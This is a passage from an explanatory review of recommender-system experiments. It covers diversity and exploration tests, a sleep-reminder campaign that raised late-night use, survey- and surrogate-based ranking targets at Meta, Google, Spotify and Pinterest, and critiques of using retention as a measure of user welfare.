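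In a 21-day test, Spotify's listeners tried more new podcasts, and GLIDE supplied about 34% of the recommendations they saw. Total engagement didn't clearly change, so the new streams probably replaced some familiar ones. This benefits listeners if they find shows they will still enjoy next year, but the test was too short to show whether they do.

The results on the Asian video service are harder to interpret. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, or 71 minutes per 100 recommendations. Clicks rose by 2.75 per 100 recommendations, and an average video lasts about three minutes, so the extra clicks would account for only about 8 of those 71 minutes if people watched each video to the end. Most of the gain must come from people watching more of what they clicked or choosing much longer videos. The researchers assigned whole users to the groups but calculated their margins of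 error from 27 million individual recommendations. One user's responses tend to resemble one another, so the real margins are probably wider.

The gain in clicks was 25 percentage points higher for users under 30 than for users over 60. The researchers warn that the method can backfire with people who prefer what they know.

### Small gains and missing failures

Most of these results come from researchers employed by the company whose service they tested. They have access that outsiders lack, but the bias towards publishing successes applies here too. If a company tried 40 changes that did nothing, about one would look like a significant improvement by chance. Kuaishou's gain in daily users is only just significant, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.13%. Zhang and colleagues say that most changes to a mature recommender have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement. Readers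 can't tell how often adding variety works without seeing the failed tests, so the unsuccessful versions that Chen and colleagues published are unusually valuable.

It is also hard to credit the gains to variety itself. GLIDE and Dewu's new source each gave the ranking model more candidates, generated by a more powerful kind of model than many older recommenders use. Users might have responded just as well to better suggestions of a familiar kind. Kuaishou's change corrected errors in the training data, which could improve predictions for everyone, regardless of its effect on diversity. A third group that got equally good but familiar suggestions from the same model would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of better suggestions. The comparison of spreading with the bonus is the closest to such a test, and it suggests that variety helps when it leads people to something they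 like.

Still, companies in different countries showed people less familiar items without losing engagement, and Google and Kuaishou also found that more people came back. If accuracy on past behaviour were a perfect guide to what users want, deliberately departing from it should have reduced use. But the measured gains in return visits were small, and no test lasted longer than three months.

### A sleep campaign that kept people up

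One further experiment shows how an exploration test can succeed by its own measures and still leave users worse off. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. In spring 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For just over a week, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

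The three researchers, all at a US university, analysed 200,000 users, half from the treatment group. Only 18% of that half received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Even so, during the campaign the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

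Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. The app had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and because they rarely saw any, it could not detect their interest. The reminders worked as accidental exploration. When users watched them, the app detected the interest and changed what it showed them afterwards.

Several findings support this explanation:

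- The mix of recommended videos changed for at least eight weeks. Games gained 3.9% in their share of the feed and anime gained 2.5%, while books lost 2.4% and current affairs lost 1.3%.
- Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.
- Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, it should have risen too.

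The evidence for retraining is weaker than the evidence that use increased. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games did. People may also watch more games and anime late at night, and if so, anything that kept them up would have shifted their feeds the same way. The researchers expected the strongest response from users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

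If the explanation is right, the true effect may be larger than the measured one. The recommender learns partly from all users' behaviour, so some of what it learned from the treatment group would also have changed the control group's feeds. Su and colleagues tried to prevent this same leakage.

By the usual measures, the campaign did very well as exploration. It changed at most one video in a feed of about 400 a day, uncovered interests that the system had missed, and raised total use by about 15 times as much as Dewu's change raised viewing time. But the company had intended the campaign to get people to bed, and they stayed up later for at least two months. Luo and colleagues did not measure how users slept or felt, and they leave the effect on welfare open.

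## Experiments that replace clicks as the target

Most of the tests described so far changed which items people saw but left the recommender optimizing for clicks, plays or watch time. Other teams have instead trained the system to predict something they consider a closer measure of value, such as users' survey answers or whether people are still using the service weeks later.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used models that predict survey answers about individual items. It finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings more people back than a chronological feed, and that adding survey answers can increase retention further. Few people propose dropping engagement altogether, so the debate is mostly about which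 other signals to add.

### From a survey answer to a ranking rule

A survey can cover only a tiny share of the videos people see, so a platform has to predict the remaining answers. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, did this for a personalised video feed in four steps:

1. The app picked videos at random, including ones people had skipped, and asked how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like that one. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, on a five-point scale.
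2. The researchers reweighted the answers to make up for the kinds of people who tend to ignore surveys.
3. They trained a model to estimate $p$, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. Its inputs include the user's predicted chance of engaging with the video, their past habits and the video's topic.
4. They used $p$ to adjust the existing ranking score.

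The adjustment follows a simple rule:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With invented values of 0.05 and 0.5, three videos would change places as follows.

| Video | Old score | $p$ | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
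| Celebrity gossip | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cookery | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Woodworking | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.55 |

The cookery video keeps its score because the model's prediction for it falls between the two thresholds. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the model's positive predictions were right, and the lower one so that 60% of its negative predictions were right. Leaving neutral answers aside, about two in five demotions would therefore affect a video that the user would have answered positively about.

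### What the answers predicted

The researchers also tested whether the answers helped predict who would watch videos on the app the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of each person's engagement, that day's activity and details of the video. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time, including two alternative questions they had asked other users.

| Added to the baseline | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
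|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. That gain came from people's real answers, but the live system has only predicted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the real answers were only weakly related to any single engagement signal, so a model that predicts them largely from engagement probably loses much of what made them useful. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically correlated with users' actual answers at only about 0.2.

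In a 14-day live test, the new rule raised sessions per user by 0.030%, with a 95% interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. Skips fell by 0.188%, reported content by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The paper labels these changes as percentages in a table heading but as percentage points in the text. They are probably relative changes, because sessions per user is a count and cannot change by percentage points.

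Someone who opens the app five times a day would then open it one extra time in just under two years. Complaints fell far more, so the test is better evidence that the rule removes videos people dislike than that it makes them open the app more often.

### Early signs of a late outcome

A company that cares about the next two months can't wait two months to judge every recommendation. It can use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. Medical researchers do this when they measure cholesterol in a trial of a heart disease drug.

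Suppose that 60% of people who return to a new podcast within a week are still listening two months later, compared with 10% of everyone else. A new recommender raises the share who return within a week from 20% to 30%. The surrogate then predicts that two-month listening will rise from 20% to 25%.

This prediction is valid only if, among people who behave alike in the first week, the choice of recommender makes no difference to the later outcome. Suppose the new system got its extra returns by favouring shows that end on a cliffhanger, and only 30% of its first-week returners stay. Two-month listening would then fall to 16%, even though the surrogate predicted a rise. The pattern in the old data must also still hold for today's users and podcasts.

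A Google team led by Yuyan Wang brought surrogates to recommender training in 2022. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), the team showed that well-chosen user behaviours can serve as rewards for a system meant to improve long-term engagement. Choosing them well is difficult because a behaviour can predict which users stay without causing them to stay.

Spotify relies less on any one surrogate by treating early signals as imperfect and correcting them as time passes. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding podcasts that people keep playing over the 60 days after a recommendation. A new show has no 60-day record, so the model learns from older shows how each day's listening relates to the final total. It then combines more than 50 early signals into an estimate for the new show, with a margin of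 error.

For example, suppose new shows average 5 days of listening per person over the 60 days, with a standard deviation of 2. Data from one show's first week predict 9 days, with a standard error that is also 2. Since the two spreads are equal, the average and the forecast get equal weight, and the estimate is 7, with a standard error of 1.4. A few weeks later, the forecast from the show's data is still 9, but its standard error has fallen to 0.5, so the estimate rises to 8.8. Thompson sampling, described earlier, uses the standard errors of these estimates to keep trying shows that might still turn out well.

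Zhang and colleagues report that this approach significantly outperformed one without the progressive signals in an A/B test, and Spotify now uses it in production. If a surrogate makes the model's estimate for a show wrong, the 60-day data eventually correct it.

### Saved and opened again

Pinterest's surrogate is whether people return to the images they save. Jiang and colleagues found that users who soon revisited a saved image were active on more days in the following month. They note that being active may instead cause the early revisits, since active users are likely to come back sooner.

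Even so, they added to the ranking model a prediction of how likely a user was to save an image and then revisit it. They counted a revisit if the user opened the image again within a week or scrolled past it in their own collection on the day they saved it. Scrolling past was nearly three times as common as reopening, so the model learned in large part to predict scrolling.

In a two-month test of a different target, with about 12 million users in each group, people opened saved images within a week 1.18% more often. Total time on Pinterest rose by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%. A test of this length gives stronger evidence on retention than a two-week test could. Jiang and colleagues mention that clicks and saves had fallen by more than 1% when Pinterest deliberately made recommendations more diverse.

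The new target also changed what people saved. Users had often saved images about crafts, parenting and health without revisiting them, and the researchers note that these topics involve real-life activities. In the test, saves tended to rise most for topics with high predicted revisits, such as beauty and architecture, and to fall for finance and health. The surrogate understates how much Pinterest helps someone who saves an exercise routine, learns it and never looks at it again.

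### Clicks that people regret

Another approach still uses clicks but doesn't treat them all alike. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "tolerance" to mean clicking out of curiosity, continuing to watch and ending up uninterested. An ordinary recommender counts this as a success and looks for similar videos. In a survey the researchers ran through a Chinese site for software developers, 59% of respondents said the experience left them frustrated or feeling that they had wasted their time.

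The researchers changed the training data of a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. If someone clicked on a video but watched a smaller share of it than they usually do, the system no longer counted the click as a full success. Two tests treated it as a failure, and two others as a weak success, with less weight the further the viewing fell below that person's average. Each test lasted seven days and had 80,000 users in its experimental group.

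| How the system counted short viewing | Next-day return | Time on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failure, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak success, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak success, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four tests, people returned slightly more often but spent less time on the service. A company that judged the change by watch time would have rejected it. Zou and colleagues suggest that people didn't value most of the lost minutes, which fits the earlier model of impulse and considered preference.

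The evidence on return is weak, though. The researchers give no margins of error, and their averages don't quite match their daily figures, which for the last test have a mean of +0.78%. Return was higher than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days, and the simple average over all 28 is +0.49%. If the days were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 0.9%, but no single test's result can be distinguished from chance.

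The definition of tolerance is also crude. Many people will watch about half of their videos for less than their own average watch time, and they don't regret all of those. For example, a viewer who stops a repair video after finding the right screw has had a successful visit.

### Helping people who might leave

A job site's ranking may give the least exposure to the people most likely to leave. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) studied Wantedly Visit, where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and invite some of them to talk. The old system maximised the expected number of matches, which concentrated recruiters' attention on candidates who already had plenty. Users with very few matches were much more likely to stop using the site, while extra matches hardly changed successful users' chance of staying.

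The new version raised the scores of candidates who had received fewer than three recent invitations, as long as they had a reasonable chance of a match. The boost shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a recruiter's list, so it didn't create new favourites.

The researchers assigned about 3,000 recruiters to each version for four weeks and followed roughly 20,000 candidates per group. The odds that a candidate would stop using the site were 4.3% lower with the new version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 10% lower to 1% higher. Many candidates also appeared in the lists of both groups of recruiters, which makes the comparison less clear. Ute and colleagues call the result inconclusive and found no sign that companies left more often.

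Having few matches may not cause people to leave either. Someone who isn't looking hard for a job may fill in little of their profile, receive few invitations and soon stop logging in, and ranking them higher wouldn't change that.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers can't change a platform's target, but they can compare its ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants judged the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The table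 gives the difference between the two lists in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

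Overall, readers preferred the engagement ranking by only 0.06 standard deviations. If we picked one tweet at random from each list, they would prefer the engagement-ranked one about 52% of the time, or about 45% for political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so time spent greatly overstated how much they preferred it.

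Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So a feed built on stated preferences could be both more pleasant and politically narrower. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, this narrowing disappeared.

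The choice was limited to about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. The study also captured only a single moment, so it doesn't show what people would think of such a feed after a month or what they would start posting in response.

A newer study suggests that some forms of engagement may be worse guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to label the values in posts from accounts those users followed. The posts broadly matched the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' values.

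Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, while replies did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. Twitter's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Giving replies less weight might bring the feed closer to users' values without any survey. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and it rests on only 961 recorded reactions from 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch remained for Democrats but not for Republicans.

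### Whether coming back means being better off

Apart from these two studies of Twitter, all the experiments in this section judge success mainly by whether people keep using something. Retention has advantages over clicks, because people may click on a misleading title but have a reason to leave a service that keeps giving them nothing. In the model of impulse and considered preference, however, users leave only when visits do them no good on average, so retention would protect them from little except the worst outcome.

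Meta's results give a further reason for doubt, because knowing whether a video had been worth someone's time did not improve predictions of whether they would watch again the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues attribute this to a shortcoming of the question. The problem may equally be next-day return, which would be a poor measure of value if people come back whether or not their time was well spent. The effect of one video might be too small to detect, but the question about returning also concerned one video, and it did improve the predictions. People who can't stop watching could honestly answer that they are very likely to return.

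Habit also distorts comparisons between possible improvements. Suppose that 80 of a service's 100 users open it every day whatever it shows, and the other 20 return only if their last visit was worthwhile. If half of visits are worthwhile, 90 people return each day. If better recommendations make 60% of visits worthwhile, 92 return. If the service instead sends notifications that bring back half of those who would have stayed away, 95 return. A company that optimised retention would choose the notifications, even though the five extra people are ones whose last visit wasn't worthwhile.

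Leaving a job site can even be the best result, if the person has found a job. Wantedly Visit counted people as lost if they didn't log in during the four-week test, which may have included some of these people.

One option is to ask people what they prefer on reflection and give those answers more weight. This avoids some of the bias towards impulse, but people may still ask for things that harm them. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos, and ask whether a service should override that wish.

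User controls, a second approach, let people correct the system without waiting for a survey. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading about a friend's possible illness. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe what they want in their own words, though the system combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner argues that a request to drop a topic should hold for a stated period even if the person later clicks on a related article.

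Controls help only those who use them, and Cunningham and colleagues report that few people do. People are also poor judges of whether controls work. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make users more satisfied, and users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked.

A third approach is to run experiments for longer. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these people were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Tests lasting the usual one or two weeks would have favoured the clickbait and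 the tabloid-style videos.

Longer tests that record only use would still miss habits that people wish they could break. Companies could ask users about their well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 answers in each group. The largest services could collect that many, but a survey inside the app would miss everyone who had already left.
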